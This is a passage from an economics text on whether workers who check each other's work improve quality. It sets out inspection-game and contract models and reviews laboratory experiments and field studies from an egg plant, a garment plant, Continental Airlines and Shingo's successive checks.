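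When s is zero, a colleague's slacking costs her nothing, so she has nothing to resent. When λ is zero, she loses money but gets no satisfaction from retaliating. In either case the right-hand side is zero and she doesn't report him. If the colleague works harder than the norm, the right-hand side is negative, and she would feel worse for reporting him.

A worker gains more from effort when his colleagues report slacking. Suppose each unit of effort costs him £5 and lowers the chance of a £20 fine by 10 percentage points, which is worth £2. On a fixed wage he slacks, because £2 is less than £5. A 20% profit share adds another £2 per unit, and he still slacks. But suppose the profit share also leads his colleagues to report him, and each unit of effort reduces their reports enough to cut the chance of a fine by a further 10 points. His total return is then £6 per unit, so he works. In Carpenter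 and colleagues' laboratory experiment, effort was indeed highest where workers both shared profits and could report each other.

Some of this follows from how the model measures resentment. A worker who hates shoddy gloves might report them even on a fixed wage, but in this model her anger depends entirely on the money she has lost. The model also omits a selfish motive: a worker with a large profit share might report a slacker in the hope of higher profits next month. More important for hard-to-observe quality, the model assumes that workers see each other's effort for free and that only reporting has a cost. If finding a fault takes £5 of working time, a worker has to decide whether to look before she knows of anything to resent.

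### Why checking fades when the work is good

Checking is worthwhile only when the defect rate is above some minimum, and checking can push the rate below it. If a colleague checks every piece, the producer takes care. She then finds no defects and stops checking, so he becomes careless and she has a reason to start again.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. In the team of three, a defect costs the checker £100 and a check costs £5. For simplicity, assume that a careless piece is always defective, a careful one never is, and only one colleague can check. Suppose that carelessness leaves the producer £10 better off if nobody catches it, even after he pays his share of the defect's cost. If the checker catches it, he has to redo the piece and face criticism, which leaves him £30 worse off than if he had taken care.

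No fixed pattern is stable, because one of the two workers would always gain by changing. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each behaves unpredictably and neither could do better by changing alone. The checker is indifferent between checking and not checking when the producer is careless with 10% of pieces, as the table shows. The producer is indifferent when he has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, since three gains of £10 then balance one loss of £30. A check catches only half of the defects, so she must check half of the pieces to catch him that often. At these rates, 7.5% of all pieces leave the team with a defect.

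Harsher punishment reduces checking but leaves the rate of carelessness unchanged. If the producer's loss when caught rises from £30 to £70, the rate of carelessness in the new equilibrium is still 10%, but the checker now needs to check only a quarter of the pieces to keep him indifferent between being careful and careless. She checks no more than that because at any higher rate he would become careful and she would be wasting her time. To reduce carelessness, the employer has to change the checker's costs and benefits. If a check costs £2 instead of £5, carelessness falls to 4%. If the team doubles to six and everything else stays the same, it rises to 20%.

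The managers in Shenzhen checked a fixed share of the students' work each day. Because this rate was set in advance, they could keep checking even when the work was good. A peer who checks only when they benefit from it cannot commit to doing the same.

People don't randomize over each piece, and real teams may drift between vigilance and neglect instead of settling at these averages. Honest mistakes can also keep workers checking. If more than 10% of pieces are defective even when the producer does his best, his colleague always has a reason to check, and the producer always has a reason to take care. Peer monitoring should therefore last longer in error-prone work than in work that people can do almost perfectly.

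### Paying one person to work and to watch

If workers could see each other's actions without effort, a principal could use their reports to write a much better contract. Ma (1988) showed in *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents* that a suitable contract would then make efficient work the only equilibrium. Park and Song (2025) point out in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams* that this result requires observation to be effortless and perfect. When watching takes effort, a worker who expects her colleague to work has no reason to watch him, so the two can't both work and watch each other in equilibrium.

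Park and Song's solution is a bonus that the principal promises but never has to pay. Two workers do separate tasks, and their project succeeds only if both tasks are complete. Suppose working costs each of them £10 and guarantees their task gets done, while a slacker's task gets done half the time by luck. Watching the other worker costs £2 and, if that worker is slacking, produces proof half the time.

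If each worker earns £21 when the project succeeds, both will work as long as each trusts the other to. But if one expects the other to slack, she does better by slacking too. The principal could remove the doubt by paying one of them just over £40, enough to make her work whatever her colleague does, and the other just over £20. That costs over £60 instead of £42.

Now add a bonus of £110 for proof that the colleague slacked, payable only if the project succeeds anyway. A worker's average gain, after her costs, is then:

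| Her choice | Colleague works | Colleague slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Work and watch | £9.00 | £26.00 |
| Work without watching | £11.00 | £0.50 |
| Slack and watch | £8.50 | £17.00 |
| Slack without watching | £10.50 | £5.25 |

A worker's best choice is to work and watch if she thinks her colleague will slack, and to work without watching if she thinks he will work. With a bonus this large, slacking isn't her best choice even when she is unsure what he will do. Both workers can figure this out, so both work, neither watches, and the principal pays only the £42 in wages. The bonus has to depend on success, because otherwise a worker who expected her colleague to slack could also slack, watch him and collect it.

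The result is clever but would be fragile in a real workplace. The bonus is more than twice the total wage bill, so two friends could agree that one will slack while the other reports him. In the example, they would make £36.50 between them instead of £22, and the slacker would give up only 50 pence. The theory also requires proof that a court or manager would accept, and a principal who can tell whether the project succeeded. Where quality is hard to observe, the principal may not find out for months, if ever.

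Marx and Squintani reach a similar result with a duty instead of a bonus. The employer instructs two workers to work hard and to monitor each other. If output is high, nobody checks whether they monitored each other. If output is low and a worker has no evidence against her colleague, she must have either slacked or failed to report him. Either way she has broken her instructions, so the employer can punish her individually, which avoids the legal objection to joint liability. Both workers therefore work hard, and neither needs to monitor. In their model, however, output is low only when somebody slacks. If a shortage of leather could also reduce it, the employer would be punishing workers who had done nothing wrong.

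Simpler contracts may be enough if workers can see one another's progress. Yang (2003), in *Short-lived Teams with Mutual Monitoring*, found that when team members periodically observe each other's effort, free riding is milder and the wage needed to make them work is lower. This holds for jobs in which each additional bit of effort adds more than the last, or that produce most of their value on completion.

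### Peers or a specialist inspector?

The best argument for using peers is that they have information an inspector lacks. Freeman and colleagues asked workers to rate, from 0 to 10, how easily they could see whether their co-workers were working well or poorly. In a national American survey, 49% gave the highest score and another 28% gave between 7 and 9. In fourteen companies with group incentives, 62% gave at least 7. Workers were rating their own ability to see this, and may have overrated it. The question was also about how well colleagues work in general, which is easier to judge than a hidden fault in one piece.

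Marx and Squintani give another reason, which holds even if peers know no more than the principal. A principal who monitors workers herself has to check some of the time, or nobody will fear being caught. If she gives peers the duty to monitor each other, that can deter slacking without anyone spending time on checks. Petersen adds that group incentives save the cost of a supervisor and let workers set their own pace. In British mining, managers eliminated almost all supervisors when they introduced group incentives in 1977–78.

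However, peers stop producing while they check, and each receives only a fraction of the benefit. Petersen describes a supervisor as the classic solution to free riding, a solution the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz developed fully in 1972. They proposed that the supervisor keep whatever is left after paying everyone else, which gives him a reason to supervise well. In the £300 example, a supervisor who bears the whole loss from a defect will check whenever the defect rate is above 3.3%, however many people he supervises. Park and Song agree that a principal who can monitor accurately at negligible cost will do better than under any peer scheme.

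Workers may also prefer that nobody monitors their colleagues closely. *Monitoring Team Members* (Camboni and Porcellacchia, 2022) models a firm that pays some workers extra so that they will work even if they suspect others of slacking. Workers whose effort is easier to observe can compete for that extra pay, so each worker gains when her colleagues stay hard to monitor. Camboni and Porcellacchia conclude that firms should hesitate to delegate monitoring to senior workers, especially team managers, who typically receive the most extra pay.

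Most specialist inspectors don't own the business. An inspector on a fixed salary gains nothing from finding a defect, and one who earns a fee for each piece has the same reason to hurry as the workers he inspects. An owner who hires an inspector therefore has to check the inspector instead of the work, though that is a smaller problem. This arrangement works well when faults are rare, the team is large and anyone with the right training can see defects in the finished piece, but it works poorly when a fault is visible only while somebody is making the piece.

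## Do workers report poor work when they share the gains?

In the reciprocity model of Carpenter and colleagues, a worker pays to report a slacking colleague only if the slacking has cost her money. To test this, the researchers randomly divided 264 students into 66 "firms" of three workers and a manager. Some firms shared their profits with the workers, some let workers report each other, some did both and some did neither.

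### Four kinds of firm

In each period, a worker received a wage of 50 experimental dollars (E$50) and chose an effort level from 1 to 8. Each unit of effort cost him E$5 and added E$25 to the firm's profits. The manager received a wage of E$100 and, in the fixed-wage firms, all the profits.

In the profit-sharing firms, each of the three workers received 12% of the profits and the manager kept the other 64%. A unit of effort by any worker brought all three E$3 each, but still left the worker who made it E$2 worse off. Each worker earned E$36 if all three chose the lowest effort and E$64 if all three chose the highest, but whatever the other two did, a worker earned most by choosing the lowest.

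After choosing, the workers saw exactly how much effort each of their colleagues had made. The manager saw only the firm's total effort and an unreliable warning. A flag appeared beside a worker's number with probability

0.53 − 0.03 × effort

so it picked out the laziest possible worker half the time and the hardest possible worker 29% of the time. The manager could fine anyone E$20, at a cost of E$5 to herself. In firms with reporting, a worker could pay E$5 to tell the manager that a colleague had made "low effort". Reports could be false, and the manager could ignore them. She learned what each worker had really done only after deciding on the fines.

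The students played five unpaid practice periods with a fixed wage and no reporting, then ten paid periods in the same groups. If they had cared only about their own earnings, nobody would have paid to report or to fine, and every worker would have chosen an effort of 1. Fining every flagged worker would not have raised that effort, because an extra unit of effort lowered a worker's expected fine by only E$0.60.

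| Firm | Mean effort (1–8) | Chance of a fine | Accurate decisions on fines | Manager's earnings per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 2.1 | 47% | 49% | E$101 |
| Fixed wage and reporting | 2.8 | 43% | 51% | E$153 |
| Profit sharing | 3.8 | 34% | 55% | E$183 |
| Profit sharing and reporting | 4.9 | 27% | 75% | E$237 |

Profit sharing raised effort by 1.7 units even without reporting, although a selfish worker would not have worked harder in response. Adding reporting to profit sharing raised effort by another 1.1 units. Managers in these firms gave up 36% of the profits but still earned more than twice as much as managers under the plain fixed wage, and about 50% more than managers who received reports and kept all the profits.

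Reporting without profit sharing had a smaller effect, and it didn't last. In the last five periods, effort in those firms was statistically indistinguishable from effort under the plain fixed wage. The early difference may have had little to do with reporting, since effort in the same groups was already just above 3 throughout the practice periods, before anyone could report. Effort declined over time in every kind of firm except those that combined profit sharing with reporting.

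### How often workers reported, and why

Each worker had two colleagues, so he could receive at most two reports per period. Workers on a fixed wage received 0.25 reports on average, and workers who shared profits received 0.36, even though they worked much harder.

The difference is clearer for the worst slackers. Using a regression, Carpenter and colleagues estimate that in the last five periods, a worker who made the lowest possible effort received about 0.77 reports with profit sharing and 0.23 without. Profit sharing therefore tripled the rate at which each colleague reported him, from roughly 12% of the time to 38%. But even workers who had seen the slacking and lost money because of it usually didn't report it.

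The model predicts that workers paid a fixed wage won't report on their colleagues. Some did anyway, but by the second half of the experiment their reports were no longer significantly related to how hard the colleague had worked, so a manager could learn little from them.

Resentment, as in the model, is a more natural explanation for the reporting than the hope of higher profits. In firms with both profit sharing and reporting, workers raised their effort by about 0.63 units in the period after a fine, which was worth E$1.89 to each colleague. A report cost E$5 and might not lead to a fine, so it would pay for itself only if the improvement lasted at least three periods, or if the threat of reports kept other people working. Resentment was also cheap to act on, since E$5 was worth about 15 American cents.

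### Fines that hit the wrong worker

The managers fined 23% of workers whom nobody had reported, 61% of those reported once and 91% of those reported twice.

Carpenter and colleagues call a manager's decision accurate if she fined a worker whose effort was 4 or lower, or spared one whose effort was 5 or higher. Under the fixed wage, managers' decisions were no more accurate than a coin toss. With profit sharing and reporting, they were accurate three times out of four. Part of that improvement came from having more hard workers, because a manager only has to avoid fining them to be right. When workers who made the same effort are compared, the advantage over fixed-wage firms falls from 26 percentage points to 14.

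Accuracy mattered because fines had opposite effects on low-effort and high-effort workers. Low-effort workers raised their effort by 0.26 units after a fine, compared with similar workers who were not fined. High-effort workers cut theirs by 0.88 units. If these averages held everywhere, at least 77% of fines would have to fall on low-effort workers for fining to raise total effort in the next period. Below that share, resentful high-effort workers would withdraw more effort than low-effort workers added. In the fixed-wage firms, workers reduced their effort by 0.40 units after a fine, while in the firms with profit sharing and reporting they increased it.

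The managers chose whom to fine, so these comparisons are not purely experimental, although the random flags influenced many of the choices. The comparisons also leave out deterrence, the extra effort of workers who feared a fine but never received one. Even so, they give employers reason to be cautious about punishing workers based on peer reports. A glove machinist who loses pay because a colleague misjudged her seams may decide that careful sewing isn't worth the effort.

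Reporters in the laboratory also had protection that few workplaces can offer. Workers learned whether they had been fined but not who had reported them, and everyone's number changed each period, so nobody could retaliate against a particular colleague.

### What employees do about a slacking colleague

In a survey of companies with group incentives, Freeman and colleagues asked some employees whether they had ever seen a colleague "not working as hard or well as he or she should" over an extended period. Of the roughly 18,700 people who answered the follow-up question, all of whom had seen one, 46% had spoken to a supervisor or manager and 34% had spoken to the colleague. Another 20% had raised the matter in a work group or team, and 29% had done nothing. (Employees could name more than one action.)

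Most employees who noticed a problem said they had acted on it. This rate is higher than in the laboratory, but the two figures measure different things. The survey covered problems that had gone on for some time, and a single conversation at any point counted as action. The laboratory workers had to decide and pay again every period. They also couldn't speak to the colleague directly, which a third of the employees had done.

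Freeman and colleagues also asked employees what they would do if they saw a coworker slacking. Among those who said they were very likely to talk to the coworker, 82% said they had done so before, compared with 6% of those who said they were not at all likely to. This suggests that answers to the hypothetical question are informative, though people may have adjusted one answer to match the other.

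After allowing for workplace size and other differences, Freeman and colleagues find that employees in the fourteen companies were more likely to act on a colleague's slacking than a national sample that included many people without any group incentive. The unadjusted survey figures offer little support for shared pay. Only 17% of the companies' employees said they would be very likely to talk to a slacking colleague, against 32% of the national sample. Freeman and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the companies' larger workplaces.

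Employees were most willing to act on poor work where they shared in the firm's gains and also took part in decisions or worked in teams. Trust in management, light supervision and a fixed wage at or above the market rate strengthened the effect of shared pay. The role of trust is plausible, because employees who expect managers to misuse a report have good reason to keep quiet. But the employees were not randomly assigned to their pay schemes. Firms that share profits may also hire people who are more inclined to speak up, or treat staff better in ways the survey did not record.

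### Judging the work of strangers

Some people will condemn a colleague's poor work even when that work costs them nothing. Horton (2010), in *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to type labels for photographs, such as "juice" and "toast" for a picture of breakfast. Most then evaluated labels by another worker, whom they would never meet. Horton and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Wielding Peer Effects in Online Production*, reanalyze four of that paper's five experiments, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

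In one experiment, 167 workers received 40 cents each for labelling a photograph and judging someone else's labels. Half judged twelve specific labels, and the others judged a single generic label. Each evaluator said whether the employer should approve the work, knowing that rejected work normally earns nothing on the platform and damages the worker's reputation. Each also divided a 9-cent bonus between himself and the other worker.

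Evaluators approved the twelve-label work 92% of the time and the one-label work 50% of the time. On average, they gave the twelve-label worker 4.9 cents of a bonus and the one-label worker 3.5 cents. They could have kept the whole bonus in either case, and they had no share in the value of the labels, so a stranger's poor work didn't reduce their income.

This seems to contradict the results from the fixed-wage firms, where reports were rare and eventually useless. One difference is that the laboratory workers had to volunteer a report and pay for it, while the online evaluators were appointed to check, had to answer yes or no, and paid nothing for either answer. Horton also suggests that the evaluators may have expected the employer to spot-check their evaluations and tried to give the verdict the employer would have given. A shared incentive may therefore matter less when somebody has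 already assigned the check and paid for the time it takes.

For each additional label workers had typed themselves, they were 5.5 percentage points less likely to approve another worker's labels. This could mean that industrious people are stricter by nature, so Horton ran another experiment in which he deliberately lowered some workers' output. After their second label, these workers saw a message saying that three was probably enough. They typed 3.0 labels on average, compared with 6.2 for workers who saw no message.

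Everyone then judged the same poor piece of work, a single generic label on a photograph full of objects. Those who had seen the message approved it 67% of the time and gave away 3.9 cents, while the others approved it 57% of the time and gave away 3.1 cents. The difference in approvals is on the edge of statistical significance, but the evidence for the difference in bonuses is stronger. Strictness therefore isn't just a fixed trait of hard workers. The message may have persuaded workers that the employer expected little, or they may have felt it was unfair to demand more of somebody else than they had done themselves.

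### High effort and broken instructions

Horton also tested whether evaluators would enforce an instruction unrelated to effort. He told 272 workers to type only two labels per photograph, then had them evaluate a worker who had typed either two or eleven. They approved the work about 87% of the time in both cases and gave the worker who had typed eleven a slightly larger bonus, though the difference was not statistically significant.

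Ignoring the limit might be harmless if the employer can delete nine labels, and the evaluators may have thought so too, but in other jobs extra effort does damage. Horton points out that a worker who switches to an easier and better method may look like a shirker to colleagues who still use the difficult one. If the employer relies on those colleagues' judgement, they could punish the improvement.

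Evaluators also tended to copy the work they judged. In an experiment with 275 workers, those who judged a photograph with eleven labels typed an average of 7.4 labels on their next task, while those who judged one with two labels typed 5.0. Both groups had started at 4.8. The workers who had been most productive on the first task responded most strongly. Among workers who had obeyed the two-label limit on their first photograph, more than 90% obeyed it again after judging a two-label piece, but only about 70% did after judging an eleven-label piece, even though the employer had repeated the limit above the photograph.

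Horton worries about a vicious circle in which workers see bad work, do less themselves, become more lenient, and so give others less reason to work hard. The experiments support some of these steps, but no group of workers went through all of them. The experiments also don't clearly show that judging sparse labels made anyone do less. Workers who judged sparse labels typed slightly more afterwards than before, but on a different photograph, and Horton had no comparison group that labelled two photographs without evaluating anything in between.

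### When the verdict divides the money

A laboratory worker who reported a colleague received none of the fine. The incentives change when peer assessments decide how a team divides its earnings, because a larger share for one member leaves less for the rest. In *Peer Evaluations And Team Performance*, Corgnet (2012) ran an experiment that used peer assessments to divide the joint profit from teams' real work. Teams performed worse with the assessments than without them.

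Teams of acquaintances did worse under peer assessment than teams of strangers. This is surprising, because acquaintances might be expected to judge each other more fairly, or at least to put more pressure on a slacker. Corgnet conjectures that friends already want to work hard for each other, and that grading undermines this motivation. A low mark from a friend may also provoke retaliation. He found that a concern for equality strongly influenced the assessments, which would make them a poor guide to who had done the most work.

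Profit sharing with reports and profit sharing with grades therefore had opposite effects on performance, although both used what colleagues knew about each other. Besides the different tasks, one likely reason is that reports were optional, cost money and singled out slackers, while grades affected every member's pay.

Peer-based bonuses don't always do harm. In *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations*, Grieder and Schuhmacher studied bonuses based partly on colleagues' evaluations. According to FernUni's project summary, *peer evaluations in bonus pool arrangements*, their laboratory experiment compared several ways of using team members' proposals and found conditions under which both evaluation quality and effort improved.

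### Visible effort and hidden quality

These experiments mostly measure how people respond to effort or quantity they can see perfectly. Workers in the laboratory firms saw a colleague's effort as a number on a screen, and evaluators on Mechanical Turk could count the labels at a glance. Horton did not judge whether labels were correct, and recorded an extra unit of output as soon as a worker started to add one. In the first evaluation experiment, the twelve labels were also more specific than the single label, so the harsh verdicts on the single label could reflect either quantity or specificity. Horton cites research by Greg Little and colleagues, who found that Mechanical Turk workers often judge others' work by readily available measures such as its quantity.

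The survey question comes closer to measuring quality, since it covered colleagues who did not work as hard "or well" as they should. But the answers don't distinguish a colleague who always arrived late from one whose work looked careful but was full of mistakes.

Judging hidden quality is harder, because the reviewer has to find the fault before deciding whether to report it. Morgan, Neckermann and Sisak (2021), in *Peer Evaluation and Team Performance*, gave groups of three students problems of this kind, such as estimating how many litres of toothpaste people in the United Kingdom use in a year. The researchers knew the answers, but the students received no feedback on their accuracy. Each student worked alone for five minutes, then the group had ten minutes to agree on an estimate.

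Some groups received a flat €15. Others could earn up to €35, depending on how close they came to the truth. A third set could earn the same accuracy-based payment, but the members voted on how to divide it. Each voted for whichever of the other two had "contributed more to the solution". A member with two votes received half of the money, one with one vote received 30%, and one with no votes received 20%.

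The groups with voting worked harder and longer than those with accuracy-based pay alone, and their members said they felt more motivated to impress each other, but their estimates were no more accurate. The votes went to students who had written more steps, or more unusual ones, on their worksheets and to those who had talked more, not to those whose own estimates had been closest.

A student who talks the others through a sensible calculation may help more than one whose private guess happened to be close. But if the votes had mainly rewarded useful help, the extra effort should have improved the estimates. Morgan and colleagues think that students put some of that effort into winning votes instead.

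*Peer Evaluation and Team Performance*, as later published in *Management Science*, adds an online experiment in which voting again did not significantly improve the groups' performance. It also proposes a second explanation for the lack of improvement, which is that under a time limit, groups that discuss a problem longer may run out of time or hand in an answer they haven't fully worked out.

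## What has mutual checking done to quality in real workplaces?

Workers who can see each other's output don't necessarily keep each other's standards up. At an egg plant in rural Peru, a worker collected fewer eggs, and a smaller share of good ones, when his neighbours were doing well. Few employers record both how good each worker's output is and which colleagues could see it being made, but researchers could work out both from this plant's records.

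### Hens of different ages

In *Input Allocation, Workforce Management and Productivity Spillovers*, Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco (2015) used daily records from one sector of the plant between March and December 2012. The sector had 41 long sheds, most of them divided between two or more workers. Each worker fed his own batch of about 10,000 hens, cleaned the facilities, and collected, sorted and stored the eggs. His work didn't depend on his neighbours', but he could see them carrying boxes of eggs to the small warehouses opposite the shed. Workers in different sheds could hardly see each other.

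The firm paid workers a fixed wage every two weeks. It also picked one day at random from each two-week period and paid a piece rate for every box a worker had collected above a threshold that day. This piece rate made up only about 7% of average pay.

The plant classed eggs as good, dirty, broken or porous. On average, 86% were good and 6% were dirty. A worker could turn a dirty egg into a good one by cleaning it, so the share of dirty eggs partly measures how careful workers were.

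Comparing neighbours' results directly would be misleading. An outbreak of disease could reduce everyone's output in a shed, and if two workers influence each other, the figures don't show who influenced whom. The researchers therefore used the age of the neighbours' hens, which changes the neighbours' output without directly affecting the worker. All the hens in a batch are the same age. At 19 weeks they lay an average of 0.06 eggs a day each, and at 22 weeks 0.50. Laying peaks at around 40 weeks and drops quickly after 70. A worker with 10,000 young hens may therefore collect 4,400 more eggs a day than he did three weeks earlier, without working any better.

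Managers usually replaced neighbouring batches at about the same time, so neighbours tended to have hens of similar ages. The researchers therefore compared days within the same week and shed, where the small remaining age differences were unrelated between neighbours. They also allowed for the age of the worker's own hens and for lasting differences between workers and between batches.

When neighbours collected 500 more eggs a day on average, a worker with the same number of hens collected about 150 fewer. The quality of his eggs also fell. A typical rise in neighbours' output (one standard deviation, or about 0.2 eggs per hen) lowered his share of good eggs by 2.85 percentage points and raised his share of dirty ones by 1.24 points. For a worker who collects 7,800 eggs a day, that means about 220 fewer good eggs, including nearly 100 that he could have cleaned. Broken eggs, hen deaths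 and the amount of feed he used showed no clear change.

The neighbours' output mattered only if the worker could easily see it. Workers in the next shed or further along his own had no detectable effect on him. Disease spreading between batches can't explain the result, because it would have made neighbours' output fall together. Theft can't either, since a worker who stole eggs would have had more of them when his neighbours' hens were laying well.

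### Why good neighbours made a worker less careful

Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco attribute the decline to how managers chose whom to dismiss. During the nine months, 26 workers left a workforce of about 100. Losing the job would have been costly, because the firm was the largest employer in the three nearest towns and paid over 50% more than the minimum wage. Managers could see how many eggs a worker collected but not how hard he worked, and a low count could result from laziness or from young hens. If they judged him partly by how well his neighbours did, productive neighbours would make his job safer.

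In the paper's model, a worker increases his effort until

(value of the job) × (gain in job security per extra egg) × (extra eggs per unit of effort) = extra cost of effort

The neighbours affect only how much an extra egg adds to his job security. If it adds less when they are doing well, he makes less effort. If managers had instead ranked workers against their neighbours, an extra egg could have become more valuable to him as the neighbours improved, and he would have worked harder.

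The plant's records of departures fit this explanation. One of the paper's estimates, based on seven-day averages, implies that collecting an extra 0.1 eggs per hen cuts a worker's odds of losing his job by 55% if his neighbours average 0.5 eggs per hen, but by only 27% if they average 0.8. The effect on output also came from the more experienced workers, who had had time to learn how managers made their decisions.

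However, this evidence is weaker than the finding about the eggs. It rests on 26 departures, and the records don't distinguish dismissals from resignations. The same estimate implies that good neighbours protected only workers whose own output was low, below about 0.4 eggs per hen. In the abstract of the version published in 2018, Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco claim only to "suggest empirically" that the effect is free riding.

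The firm already had the information to judge workers more fairly. Its veterinary unit recorded the hens' ages and each worker's daily output, but the human resources department didn't process those data. The researchers' simulations suggest that a dismissal rule based only on a worker's own output could raise production by around 20%, but they didn't cover the effect on quality.

### Did the bonus or friendship remove the effect?

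Workers whose hens were near their laying peak had a good chance of passing the bonus threshold, and the researchers found no significant effect of neighbours' output among them. In the model, a piece rate might help for two reasons. It rewards every extra box, however well the neighbours do. A worker also has to keep his job to collect the bonus, so if good neighbours make the job safer, they make the bonus more worth working for.

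But the evidence doesn't establish that the piece rate removed the effect. When neighbours collected 500 more eggs, workers with productive hens collected an estimated 49 fewer, with a margin of error from about 360 fewer to 260 more. The estimate for workers with less productive hens was 109 fewer, well inside that range. Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco call the result suggestive. They also ran this test only on the number of eggs, so it doesn't show whether the bonus protected quality. A bonus for boxes might even have discouraged workers from spending time on cleaning.

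The evidence about friendship is somewhat stronger. Workers with no friend next to them collected about 220 fewer eggs when their neighbours collected 500 more, while those with a friend there showed no significant drop. This fits Kandel and Lazear's theory of peer pressure, since slacking is less comfortable beside a friend. However, the researchers asked about friendships three months after the production records ended, so some workers may have become friends because they worked well together. This test also measured only the number of eggs.

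Productive colleagues had the opposite effect at a large American supermarket chain studied by Mas and Moretti (2009), which Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco contrast with their plant. Cashiers there worked faster when highly productive colleagues were on their shift, mainly because of social pressure from colleagues who could see them. Workers may also use what they see to improve their methods. In *Workplace Incentives and Organizational Learning*, a later paper on an egg plant in Peru, Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco found that a sudden change in the pay contract led workers to learn from each other how production worked, though the adjustment was costly for the firm.

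### Team piece rates in a garment plant

The Peruvian workers shared a risk of dismissal but not their pay. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied an American garment plant that moved from individual to group piece rates over three years. Productivity rose by 14% on average. The earliest teams gained the most, and the gains shrank as more workers joined.

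Part of that pattern may reflect who joined. At first, workers could choose whether to join a team, and the most productive tended to do so early. Many of them earned less by joining, so they must have valued something about teamwork besides the money. Teams with a wider mix of abilities also did better than more uniform teams with the same average ability. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that weaker members learned from stronger ones, and stronger members could press the others to work harder.

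Mutual monitoring could have contributed to all of this. *Peer Pressure and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti, 2015) lists monitoring among the things that the shared bonus encouraged at the plant, along with cooperation, sharing information and training one another. But the 14% measures output, so it doesn't show whether team members corrected each other's seams or divided up the work more sensibly. The organisation of the work also changed along with the pay, as it did at the shoe manufacturer Big Foot. The result shows that free riding didn't cancel out the benefits of teamwork, but it doesn't show that the garments got better.

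Relations within a team can matter as much as how it is paid. At a flower plant in Kenya, one worker supplied flowers to two others, who assembled them into bunches. The plant rotated people through these positions essentially at random. Hjort (2014), in *Ethnic Divisions and Production in Firms*, found that suppliers sent fewer flowers to colleagues from a rival tribe. Team-based pay reduced the harm. The study concerns quantity, but it suggests a difficulty for mutual checking, since a worker who returns faulty material to a hostile supplier may get less material in future.

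### Punctuality at Continental Airlines

Knez and Simester (2001) come closer to measuring quality in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*. In 1995 Continental promised each of its 35,000 hourly employees $65 for every month the airline ranked among the top five in the United States for punctuality. Punctuality is an important part of a flight's quality. An airline can measure it easily, but often can't tell which employee caused a delay.

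The theory of free riding predicts that such a bonus should achieve almost nothing. Suppose a baggage handler's carelessness lowers the chance of the month's bonus by one percentage point, which is a lot for one person at a large airline. The employees together lose $22,750 on average, but he loses only 65 cents. A crew of ten loses $6.50 in total, so they have little financial reason to tell him to hurry up.

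Continental was in the middle of a wider turnaround when the bonus began, which could also have improved punctuality. Knez and Simester therefore compared airports where Continental's own employees ran ground operations with airports where outside contractors did, because the contractors' staff weren't eligible for the bonus. On-time departures improved more at the airports with Continental staff. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, although the airline hadn't chosen at random which airports to outsource.

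Knez and Simester explain the result by arguing that employees worked in autonomous groups whose members could monitor each other. Members of a gate or ramp crew can see who is late or careless, and they depend on each other to get the plane away on time. This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the measured improvement in punctuality, because flight records don't show whether a colleague's remark got a plane away sooner. If it is right, the crews were probably not responding only to their share of the bonus. The monthly target may also have given them a common goal and made it more acceptable to criticise a colleague who was holding everyone up.

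### Checking a part before adding to it

Manufacturers can build mutual checking into the job itself. Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer who advised Toyota and many other companies, described a method he called successive checks in *Zero Quality Control* (1986). Each worker inspects the part she receives before starting her own operation. If she finds a fault, she sends the part back to the worker who made it, who corrects it and deals with the cause at once. Shingo recommended checking only a few important points so that inspection wouldn't slow the line too much.

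The next worker on the line is often well placed to judge a part because she handles it anyway and knows what it has to do in the following step. A slightly bent bracket may look fine to the person who pressed it, but it won't line up with the holes when the next worker tries to attach it. She also has less reason to excuse its faults because she didn't make it. Shingo thought that workers who inspect their own output may be too lenient or may overlook the same slip twice.

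She has a motive to check as well as the knowledge. A bad part makes her own operation harder, and once she has worked on it, a later inspector may blame her for the fault. Refusing the part at the handover shows where the fault came from. She therefore has a stake like that of the named checker who is penalized for the defects she misses, but the employer doesn't have to work out a penalty for each one.

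Mutual checking can also catch faults sooner. Suppose a press making 60 parts an hour slips out of alignment. If the parts sit in a bin for four hours before an inspector looks at them, 240 will be faulty. If the next worker checks each part as it arrives, the operator may learn of the problem after one or two. Even if the final inspector caught every bad part, the factory would have about 238 more to scrap or repair.

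If the next worker catches 80% of the faults in an operation and nobody else checks it, one fault in five gets through. Three workers who each caught 80%, and whose misses were unrelated, would let through fewer than one in a hundred, but each would have to check three earlier operations instead of one. Pieceworkers also lose pay when they stop to check, so successive checks suit an assembly line on hourly pay better than individual piecework, where they are most needed, unless the employer pays for the checking time or refuses to pay for faulty finished goods.

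Shingo reported large falls in defects at factories that adopted the method. But he was a consultant promoting it, and his before-and-after figures include no comparison with similar lines that didn't adopt it. As evidence, they are therefore closer to managers' accounts than to the egg study, even though they count actual defects. Shingo came to prefer preventing mistakes at their source, with devices such as a fixture that a part fits only the right way round, because a successive check finds a fault only after somebody has made it.

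### Conditions that favour better quality

Five conditions seem likely to help mutual checking improve quality. The evidence for them is uneven, and some of it comes from workplaces where one of them was missing.

| Condition | Main evidence | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can see the quality of each other's work | Successive checks | Defects, without a comparison group |
| Employers can trace a fault to its cause | Fujian factories; egg plant | Quality, where tracing was poor |
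| The checker bears some of the cost of a fault | Continental Airlines; garment plant | Punctuality at the airline; output at the plant |
| Teams are small and stable | Garment plant; friends at the egg plant | Output only |
| Managers act on what they learn | Laboratory firms; Chinese medical-products factory | Effort and output |

Working within sight of each other helps quality only if workers can see how good each other's work is. The neighbours at the egg plant could count each other's boxes but had less opportunity to see whether the eggs inside were dirty. Knowing when they are being watched may also affect how people work. In a laboratory experiment with shared pay, Corgnet and colleagues found that letting participants watch each other's screens reduced idle Internet browsing only when a message told people that they were being watched.

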